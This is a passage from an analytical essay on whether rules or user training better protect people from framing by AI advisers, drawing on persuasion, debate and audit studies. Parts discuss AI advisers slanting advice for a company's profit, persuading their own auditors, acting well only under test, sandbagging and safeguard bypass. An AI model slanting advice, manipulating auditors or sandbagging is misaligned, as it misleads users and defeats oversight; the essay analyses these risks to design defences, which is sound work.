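The model overstates the effect of rules by assuming that an obeyed rule removes the whole slant. The rules that are easiest to enforce cover only numbers. Suppose a fifth of an adviser's slant comes from its choice between equivalent numbers and the rest from emphasis. A rule requiring both numbers, obeyed nine times out of ten, would then remove 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of the slant, leaving 6.9 points compared with the 4.4 left by the warnings. A ban on all slanting would cover the rest, but advisers would probably break it more often because it is harder to check.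 So p should be compared with the product of c and the share of the slant that the rule covers.

### What the averages hide

The average shift under a rule is 0.8 points, but each user is moved either by the full 8.4 points or not at all. How many users get the full slant at once depends on why the adviser breaks the rule. If the breaches are random slips, about 100,000 out of a million users get it. If the company trained its model badly or decided to ignore the rule, which has a one in ten chance of happening, all million get it. The average is 0.8 points in both cases.

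The 4.4-point effect that remained after the warnings is also an average, and some people probably resist completely while others don't resist at all. But whether someone resists depends on things that differ between people, such as how much they know and how closely they are reading, and not on a decision at the company.

Whether training or the rule protects people better depends on how close they are to changing their minds. Suppose everyone would switch treatments if an adviser shifted them by five points, and training limits everyone's shift to 4.4 points. Then training protects everyone, while the rule leaves a one-in-ten chance that everyone switches. If a three-point shift were enough, training would protect no one, and the rule would still work nine times out of ten.

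Training doesn't make the remaining errors independent, though. If everyone consults the same slanted adviser, the 4.4 points shift everyone in the same direction, and a majority vote will not cancel them out. They would partly cancel only if people consulted advisers with different slants.

Advisers from different companies may also share the same slants. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement between AI models keeps rising, while their agreement with human readers levels off at about the rate at which two readers agree with each other. Models added after the main analysis agreed with the leading models about as much as predicted. The paper treats the trend over time as only suggestive, because the newer models differ from the older ones in size and in whether their developers publish them. Agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models are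 wrong, but if a slant entered the methods or data that several companies share, changing advisers would not remove it.

People may also be less alert when a rule exists, so a patient may be least prepared when her hospital breaks it. If so, p is lower in the conversations where she needs it, and the two protections together are less effective than the model predicts.

### Do more capable advisers persuade more?

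*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI systems can out-persuade skilled people. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after discussing it by text. The comparison group had a neutral conversation about something else, so the paper's estimate of s is cleaner than the 8.4.

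| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13.9 points |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, chose the topics themselves, and could win up to £1,000. In eight hours of coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This didn't reliably make them more persuasive. The experiment shows that studying a more capable persuader doesn't quickly make someone its equal, but it trained only the persuaders, so it doesn't show that training would fail for their listeners.

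The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims each. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, that number fell to about 12 and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Listeners also barely noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

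Knowing more about the issue protected listeners only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

None of this shows that s grows steadily with general capability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. But among models that companies had refined with their own methods, greater size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released about seven months apart, moved people's opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points, a bigger gap than the one associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

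Companies can also train for persuasion directly. The same researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a listener's mind most, and sent that reply at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to about 9 points, making it roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So a business doesn't need the most capable model to build a very persuasive adviser. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

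Comparisons between generations of models give mixed results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and a video by about 14. A similar earlier study with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But the newer models also differed from one another. In the paper's second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by about 19 points and Grok 4 by about 12.

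*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between three families of models, but it compared them using only twelve studies. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models shifted the same listener's views more than smaller ones did. This is the closest match to a widening capability gap, but the listener was a small AI model, so the result may not apply to people.

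More capable advisers probably persuade more, although a company's decision to train for persuasion seems to matter at least as much as the model's size. The effect of a single conversation also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among the people they could survey again, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fading helps someone who can wait before deciding, but not a patient who signs a consent form that afternoon.

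### How p and c change with capability

No experiment seems to have given the same warning to people facing a weaker and a stronger adviser, with everything else equal, so nobody knows whether p falls as the gap widens. Orchinik and Rand come closest because their second experiment used a newer model than their first. The percentage reduction did not vary reliably across the 32 combinations of warning, topic and style of argument. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the 32 estimates were imprecise, and the two experiments differed in much more than the model.

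In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, p was much lower. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, and the warning and labels reduced that increase by only 5.7 points. That puts p at about 0.17, and even that reduction could be due to chance.

The same experiment suggests that recognition might fail at the first step, when people have to suspect that something is steering them. Of the people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot without a warning, only 22% thought anything had steered them. Those who did notice were usually right about the product, since about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. A more capable adviser could make steering even harder to suspect.

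Some evidence also favours the users. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it became harder to detect but lost about 60% of the influence that open persuasion had added. The possibility that users might notice a sales pitch therefore protects them even when they don't notice one, because the adviser has to hold back to avoid detection. That protection will weaken if future advisers learn to be subtle without becoming less persuasive.

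The evidence on c is just as indirect. Newer models seem better at holding to a standard under pressure. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test of 38 models in short scenes where a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, begs for a backdated doctor's note, or wants praise for quitting a job to trade shares. The oldest third of the models gave way 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. If a framing rule held up as well as the newer models did, c would be about 0.77. But the pressure in these scenes comes from the user, and an adviser bound by a rule on slanted advice would also face pressure from the company that profits from that advice.

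Models give way much more easily to instructions from the company or researcher who sets them up. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation, and in the second they did so in all but one, where Claude discussed both sides instead. Arguing one side breaks no rule in an experiment whose participants have consented, but the result shows that instructions can override a model's default balance. A framing rule that binds only the company that builds the model would therefore not cover the bank or clinic that writes the instructions.

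Even simple rules can fail when they exist only as instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues told AI models to match the length of the debaters' messages, but some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers fixed this by counting the words and resetting each model's target every day until the average was right. Similarly, in their work on probability wording, Zhang and colleagues found that putting both probabilities in the question worked far better than telling the model to consider both. So how well a rule works depends heavily on whether somebody measures compliance and corrects it.

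### Auditing an adviser that knows more than the auditor

Slant is hard to measure, unlike word counts. Suppose an adviser breaks a rule in a fraction b of its conversations, and an auditor recognises a fraction d of the breaches she reads. Her chance of finding at least one breach in n conversations is 1 − (1 − bd)ⁿ.

If the adviser breaks the rule in 1% of conversations and the auditor recognises every breach, reading 300 conversations gives her a 95% chance of finding one. If she recognises only one breach in ten, she needs to read about 3,000 for the same chance. If she finds nothing in 300 conversations and believes she would have recognised any breach, she will conclude that the adviser obeys the rule at least 99% of the time. But if she actually recognises one in ten, the same result is consistent with an adviser that obeys only 90% of the time. If she can't recognise any breaches,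 reading more conversations won't help her find them.

The capability gap lowers d because the auditor can't spot a missing consideration unless she knows it exists. She has to judge whether the adviser's 37 claims were a fair selection from everything it could have mentioned. The adviser may also persuade her to accept its view. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them, although their experiments tested members of the public, not auditors. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google expect that human review of AI systems' work on knowledge could become obsolete. They want such systems to be demonstrably competent and to make claims that others can test.

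A capable adviser might also behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some models could deliberately underperform on tests when instructed to, but found no evidence that they did so unprompted. The institute also got round the safeguards of every system it tested, although the effort required differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Those safeguards are meant to block harmful requests, not correct framing, but companies have put much more work into them than into balanced wording, so a framing rule is unlikely to be harder to get round.

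Still, an auditor has advantages that a user lacks. She only has to catch the adviser once, while a user has to resist it in every conversation. She also has time to compare thousands of conversations. And she could run the paired-prompt audit with much less medical knowledge than the adviser has, except where the slant lies in what the adviser emphasizes.

An auditor also needs access. Salvi and colleagues note that a shopping assistant is hard to audit without seeing its objectives, constraints and conversation logs. With the logs, an auditor can check real conversations, which an adviser can't recognise as tests. Without the logs, she is in much the same position as a user, though she asks more questions.

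Some rules limit the adviser's power instead of judging its content, which avoids the problem. When the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its effect fell by about 4 points. A regulator could enforce a length limit with a word counter, however much more capable the adviser was. But an adviser with fewer words has to leave more out, which would give it more room to frame by emphasis. The limit would also deprive people of useful information when the adviser is honest.

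### What an outmatched user can still do

Users can sometimes protect themselves from a slant without recognising it. A patient who routinely turns "90% survive" into "10% die" doesn't need to suspect her adviser or know more medicine than it does, because the arithmetic is the same however capable the adviser is. So for equivalency framing, this protection should hardly depend on the capability gap, provided she has the habit and remembers to use it.

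Asking the reversed question works in a similar way. Someone who has asked "Should I have the operation?" can open a new conversation and ask "Should I turn the operation down?" If the adviser recommends the operation in the first conversation and advises against it in the second, she knows the wording is influencing the advice. This is a one-person version of the paired-prompt audit. It needs no special knowledge, but no published experiment seems to have measured how much it helps.

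One reason these habits may not be enough is the number of claims. At 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, a listener hears a new one roughly every 23 seconds and can't reframe them all. She could save the effort for the one or two claims that would decide her choice, but the adviser's emphasis also influences which claims she thinks those are.

An adviser that always favours surgery will recommend it however a patient phrases her question. She can ask for the best case against surgery, but the adviser chooses which case to present. A more capable adviser knows better than she does which arguments would seriously weaken its recommendation, and it could offer her the weak ones. In this case, critics of training are right that users cannot see what has been left out.

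Critics of rules have a similar point, because a regulator often can't see the omission either. But this is a weak defense of training, which needs p to be high in the same situations. If a professional with access to the logs can't see the omission, an ordinary user won't spot it after a short lesson. So where emphasis is the problem and the adviser is much more capable than the user, c and p probably both fall, and rules are not much worse than training.

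For an ordinary decision such as blood-pressure treatment, most of the evidence favors requiring advisers to correct framing over training people to recognize it. Much of the slant is in numbers that anyone can check, and hospitals can eventually compare advice with patients' outcomes. If an adviser oversold an operation, the complications would appear in the records.

### Moral questions that no outcome can settle

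Some questions never produce such records. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity go through a "long reflection", a period of careful thought about what a good future would be, before it makes choices that it cannot undo. In Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), this comes after humanity reaches "existential security", a low risk of its own destruction. You On AI's *The Long Reflection* describes the reflection as the prize that this security makes possible. Some supporters argue that the reflection would be worth thousands of years if necessary, though supporters do not predict that it would take that long.

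People would probably do much of this thinking with AI advice. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems as they come to trust them. He added that a handful of AI companies currently decide how much discretion those systems have. If he is right, both weaknesses in the model would appear together. People would have little wish to resist their advisers, and one company's mistake would reach a large share of participants.

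Almost all the framing would come from what the adviser chose to emphasize. For example, an adviser could describe settling other star systems as giving trillions of people a chance to live, or as creating trillions of lives that nobody can promise will go well. Neither description can be calculated from the other, so the habit of restating numbers, such as reading 90% survival as 10% mortality, doesn't help.

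People also wouldn't find out afterwards which description had misled them. A surgeon's claims can eventually be checked against death rates, but a mistaken view about which lives are worth creating can seem right forever to the people who hold it. This makes p hard to improve, because learners get no feedback, and c hard to estimate, because auditors have no known correct answers to check against. In another 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill, a moral philosopher, said he had "no clue" what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

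Small shifts could also build up over time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If someone talked to the same slanted adviser every month, and each conversation added the same push, her total shift would approach the shift from one conversation divided by 0.6. The 4.4-point shift that remains after training would grow to about 7.3 points, and an unprotected user's 8.4-point shift would grow to 14. Nobody has tested whether effects add up like this, and people might instead grow bored or suspicious.

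Second, a rule has to hold many times. Suppose companies replace their advisers ten times during the reflection, and each generation has an independent 90% chance of obeying the rule. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. One bad generation would matter little if later ones could correct it, but it could matter a great deal if people made an irreversible choice while relying on it. When a mistake is permanent, the chance that everyone is moved at once matters more than the average shift. This makes the case for training stronger than it is in medicine, even though people might be easier to sway on these questions.

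Rules could also entrench mistakes. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future, since they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. A rule that lists the considerations a balanced moral answer must include would lock in such a guess on a smaller scale. A list written two centuries ago might well have left out the interests of animals, and advisers who followed it would have kept leaving them out. People trained to ask what is missing could at least have noticed the omission.

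Others think that human judgment is the wrong thing to protect. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. On this view, keeping today's human values in charge is the greater danger. The proposal applies only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. But testing them on moral questions raises a harder version of the audit problem, since testers would have to distinguish a system that had changed its mind for good reasons from one that had drifted. If testers could do that, framing by those systems would already be much less worrying.

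Delay is a protection that does not depend on anyone's ability to judge the arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappeared within ten months. A rule requiring a long gap between hearing an adviser's case and making an irreversible choice would let much of the influence fade, and anyone could check that the time had passed. The rule would work only if people stopped consulting the same adviser in the meantime. It would also weaken the effect of good arguments, unless people wrote down their reasons and reread them later.

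## Can the two approaches be combined?

A waiting period in which people write down their reasons already combines the two approaches, because the rule restricts the adviser while the user does the thinking. Four other designs go further by requiring the adviser, or whoever runs it, to do something that should make the user harder to sway. The adviser asks questions before it answers, the user commits to a view before seeing the advice, a second adviser offers another frame, or the adviser gives its users practice and somebody tests them without the adviser. Only the second adviser has been tested directly against framing, and that test used people rather than AI systems.

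### An adviser that asks before it answers

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that AI advisers should behave like good philosophy tutors. Suppose a student thinks that knowing something means having a true belief and a good reason for it. Her tutor asks whether she would know it was noon if she happened to look at her watch at noon, not realizing that it had stopped at twelve. Most people answer no and revise their idea of knowledge. The tutor has asserted nothing, and Koralus argues that the new view is the student's own because she reached it through her own judgment. He considers a judgment sound if it would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions the person considered.

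Before recommending anything, a medical adviser built this way might ask a patient how she would feel if the surgeon had quoted the death rate, and how much a long recovery would bother her. These questions would alert her that another description exists, a signal LeBoeuf and Shafir found missing. They could also address emphasis frames, which arithmetic can't correct.

But Koralus recognises that questions can steer people too. He imagines a hurried customer who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery app displays the question, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" The customer worries about missing out and orders something he would not have chosen on reflection.

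The evidence that questioning builds skill is thin. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which a chatbot questioned students during a course on research methods and statistics. The students improved at tasks the course covered, such as choosing a statistical test, but not on a standard test of critical thinking. They also didn't get better at reasoning about how AI systems influence beliefs, which is the closest thing in the pilot to noticing a frame. Most often, they used the chatbot to confirm what they already thought. Early users of *Critical Inker* (2026), a prototype that questions writers about the logic of their arguments, said it prompted some reflection, but they were also irritated by questions they felt they had already answered. People who used the exploratory version of Althea, which asked for their opinions at each step, were no more accurate ten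 days later than people who used the version that gave a verdict.

### Committing to a view before seeing the advice

People who have already written down an answer have something to compare the advice with. Medicine has long used similar steps, such as requiring doctors to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

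The researchers tried three ways of making people think first. Some had to decide alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. The table pools the results from all three methods and shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| How people worked | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
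|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three ways of thinking first | 57% | 27% |

Thinking first more than tripled people's success on meals where the AI was wrong, without lowering their overall performance. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three versions of thinking first did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer is better than waiting half a minute. People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that helped them most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than the rest.

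Experts who record their own view before seeing advice still move a long way towards that advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed a sample on their own and then with AI advice, which moved them on average about half of the distance towards the AI's answer. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. Moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as the expert, but it would also mean adopting half of any slant in the advice.

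The form that people fill in should let them answer "I don't know". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without advice declined to judge about 35% of the time. With AI advice and no payment for accuracy, they declined 1% of the time, and paying them for accuracy raised this only to 7%. A person who writes "I don't know" before getting advice at least has a record that her later view came from somewhere else.

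How well this design counters framing depends on what people read before they commit. People tend to keep their first answer when they see the other wording, as many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students did. A patient who commits after reading a leaflet that gives only survival rates may therefore hold on to the leaflet's frame and resist an adviser who corrects it.

### A second adviser with another frame

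Druckman tested competing frames in a 2004 experiment that used problems with logically equivalent wordings. Some participants read one wording and chose, some read one wording and then the opposite one, and the rest read one wording and discussed the problem in a small group. In some groups everyone had read the same wording, and in others people had read different ones. Framing effects became much weaker, and often disappeared, when people also read the opposite wording or talked in a mixed group. Discussion among people who had read the same wording helped less.

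This result is better than those of Lawson and colleagues and Carling and colleagues, who showed people both wordings and found that the first kept some of its influence. Nobody seems to have worked out why. For emphasis frames, the case for a rival adviser is stronger in principle, because someone who wants the opposite outcome has a reason to mention whatever the first adviser left out.

AI researchers study a similar arrangement, called debate, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The experiments measure accuracy on factual questions, not the effects of framing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, then had them read a debate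 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and choose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

Guessing would give 50%, so the debate took people from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. The five experiments had 507 participents, about 100 each, so the nine-point difference between the two final scores could be luck. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own test provides no evidence that this rise was real (p = 1.0).

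The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also supports debate. Its 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease more accurately after a debate than after hearing one AI consultant. They were also less likely to abandon a correct belief. A consultant that agreed with them barely improved their accuracy, from 60.0% to 61.3%.

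However, slanted presentation still sways people when an opponent argues back. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read a debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use a trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

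Two features of this experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick, as a live opponent might if it noticed.

Adding advisers puts pressure on people to conform. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted whether a stranger earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second meeting with a speed-dating partner. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy over one by three or four points on income and dating, but not reliably on reoffending. Five advisers did not reliably beat one on any task.

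Tsuchiya and Baba also report how often people gave up their own answer when most of a three-adviser panel disagreed with them.

| Prediction | All three advisers agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two against one, majority right | Two against one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

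One dissenting adviser roughly halved how often people yielded to advice. But this applied to both right and wrong advice, so people became more cautious without getting much better at telling the two apart. A second adviser who uses a different frame may have a similar effect, weakening the influence of the first without showing the user which to believe.

### Practice with the adviser, tests without it

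An adviser talks to its users often enough to teach them. It could show a patient a description of a treatment, ask her to restate it in the opposite terms or name what it leaves out, and correct her answer. Nobody seems to have tried this with framing. The case for it rests on the detective games and the better of the two compound-interest lessons, both of which included practice with feedback.

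Testing people without the adviser shows how well they recognize framing on their own, which their performance with AI help may overstate. It may also preserve the skill, as repeated tests did for players of a misinformation game. Because such skills can fade within weeks, a yearly test would probably come too late.

The tests have to ask for decisions, because people can learn to name a bias without learning to resist it. Feedback also needs a correct answer. The opposite frame of "ninety per cent survive" is "ten per cent die", but nobody can say for certain whether an account of a care home mentions the garden often enough.

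### A committee with an AI adviser

Suppose a county committee of twelve has to choose between two flood schemes for 900 homes. A wall would certainly protect 300 of them. A river diversion has a one-third chance of protecting all 900 and a two-thirds chance of protecting none. The committee's clerk could combine the four designs like this:

1. The clerk writes a one-page brief from the engineers' figures, without the AI adviser, and states both the homes protected and the homes flooded under each scheme.
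2. Each member privately records a choice, or "I don't know", and ranks what matters most to her, such as certainty, cost, wildlife and fairness between neighbourhoods.
3. The AI adviser questions each member and only then makes a recommendation. Half of its questions come from a list that the clerk has collected from residents' groups.
4. A second adviser argues for the other scheme. Members then talk in groups of four that include supporters of both.
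5. Members vote and write down what changed their minds, if anything did.
6. Once a month, members do a practice session on unrelated decisions, followed by a test that outsiders have written.

Members record their views before the questioning because the adviser's questions also frame the issue. The clerk also records scores on all four measures of independent judgment. The thresholds here are invented.

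| Measure | What the clerk records | Result that triggers a change | The change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame consistency | Whether members answer test problems the same way when these return months later in the opposite wording | More than a third of answers change, mostly in the direction of the wording | More practice at restating descriptions |
| Fit with own values | Whether each vote matches the member's ranking from step 2 | Three members vote against their top concern and give no reason | The committee waits two weeks and votes again without the adviser |
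| Discernment | Share of sound practice recommendations accepted, minus share of slanted ones accepted | A fall of 20 points | Members take the next decision without the adviser |
| Unaided ability | How many missing facts members find in an outsider's brief, working alone | A lower score than before they began using the adviser | Members prepare every second decision alone |

The discernment threshold has to be that high because the committee is small. Suppose each member judges ten sound and ten slanted recommendations a month, and together they accept 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the slanted ones, a score of 40 points. With 120 judgments of each kind, the score could change by up to about 16 points from one month to the next by chance. A 10-point trigger would therefore go off repeatedly when the members' discernment hadn't changed.

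The clerk should also check which half of the score changed. If members start accepting 60% of the slanted recommendations, they need more practice at spotting slant. If they instead accept only 60% of the sound ones, the score falls by the same 20 points, but they have become too suspicious, and more of that practice could make them worse.

All this takes a lot of work. It might be worthwhile for a committee that will advise on floods for years, but a patient with one consultation could manage only the first few steps. She could still write down what matters to her before the appointment and insist on both sets of figures.

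### Who decides which frames people learn to notice?

An adviser that trains its users also chooses what they learn. Suppose the company behind the committee's adviser would profit from the wall. If members respond as people do in the disease problem, describing the options by the number of homes flooded would draw them towards the diversion, which is the gamble, and describing them by the number of homes protected would draw them towards the wall. The adviser could train members every month to see through alarming language about flooded homes and never mention the reassuring language about protected ones. Every lesson would be accurate, but members would lean towards the wall and believe they had been well trained.

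Koralus accepts that a tutor's own opinions guide which questions she asks. He doesn't think this undermines the student, who may answer differently, and he adds that a novice often can't tell what her tutor believes. That is reassuring when the tutor teaches philosophy, but it is worrying when an adviser has something to sell. Part of his answer is that users should own their sets of questions, drawing on communities they choose to join and on a market of competing sets. This would take the choice away from the adviser's company, but it would also let people pick questions that never trouble them.

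A simpler solution is for people to get the training from a source other than the adviser. This is easy for equivalency framing, because a schoolteacher or a leaflet can teach the arithmetic. Emphasis framing is harder to teach, since the teacher has to know what an adviser might leave out. Another AI system is the obvious candidate, but it may overlook the same things.

How much a second system adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 93% of the time. If they are copies of one system, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. A committee member who sees three matching answers can't tell whether the advisers are independent or copies.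 Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers all learned from the same 500 cases, and both of Carro and colleagues' debaters were the same model, so neither experiment shows what fully independent advisers would do.

Carro and colleagues have some evidence that diversity helps. In panels that lacked it, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up more often than judges who held a wrong one corrected it. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. The committee's second adviser should therefore come from a different developer or, better, be an engineer who prefers the diversion. Nobody yet knows how different two AI systems have to be, and models increasingly agree with one another, so buying from another company may not be enough.

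Having outsiders write the monthly test may matter more than having them teach the course. If the test includes slants in both directions, the scores will show when the course is lopsided. For instance, members might catch eight of ten slants towards the diversion but only three of ten towards the wall. The clerk can see this without understanding the adviser's lessons. But the outsiders, like any auditor, can test only for slants that they recognise themselves.
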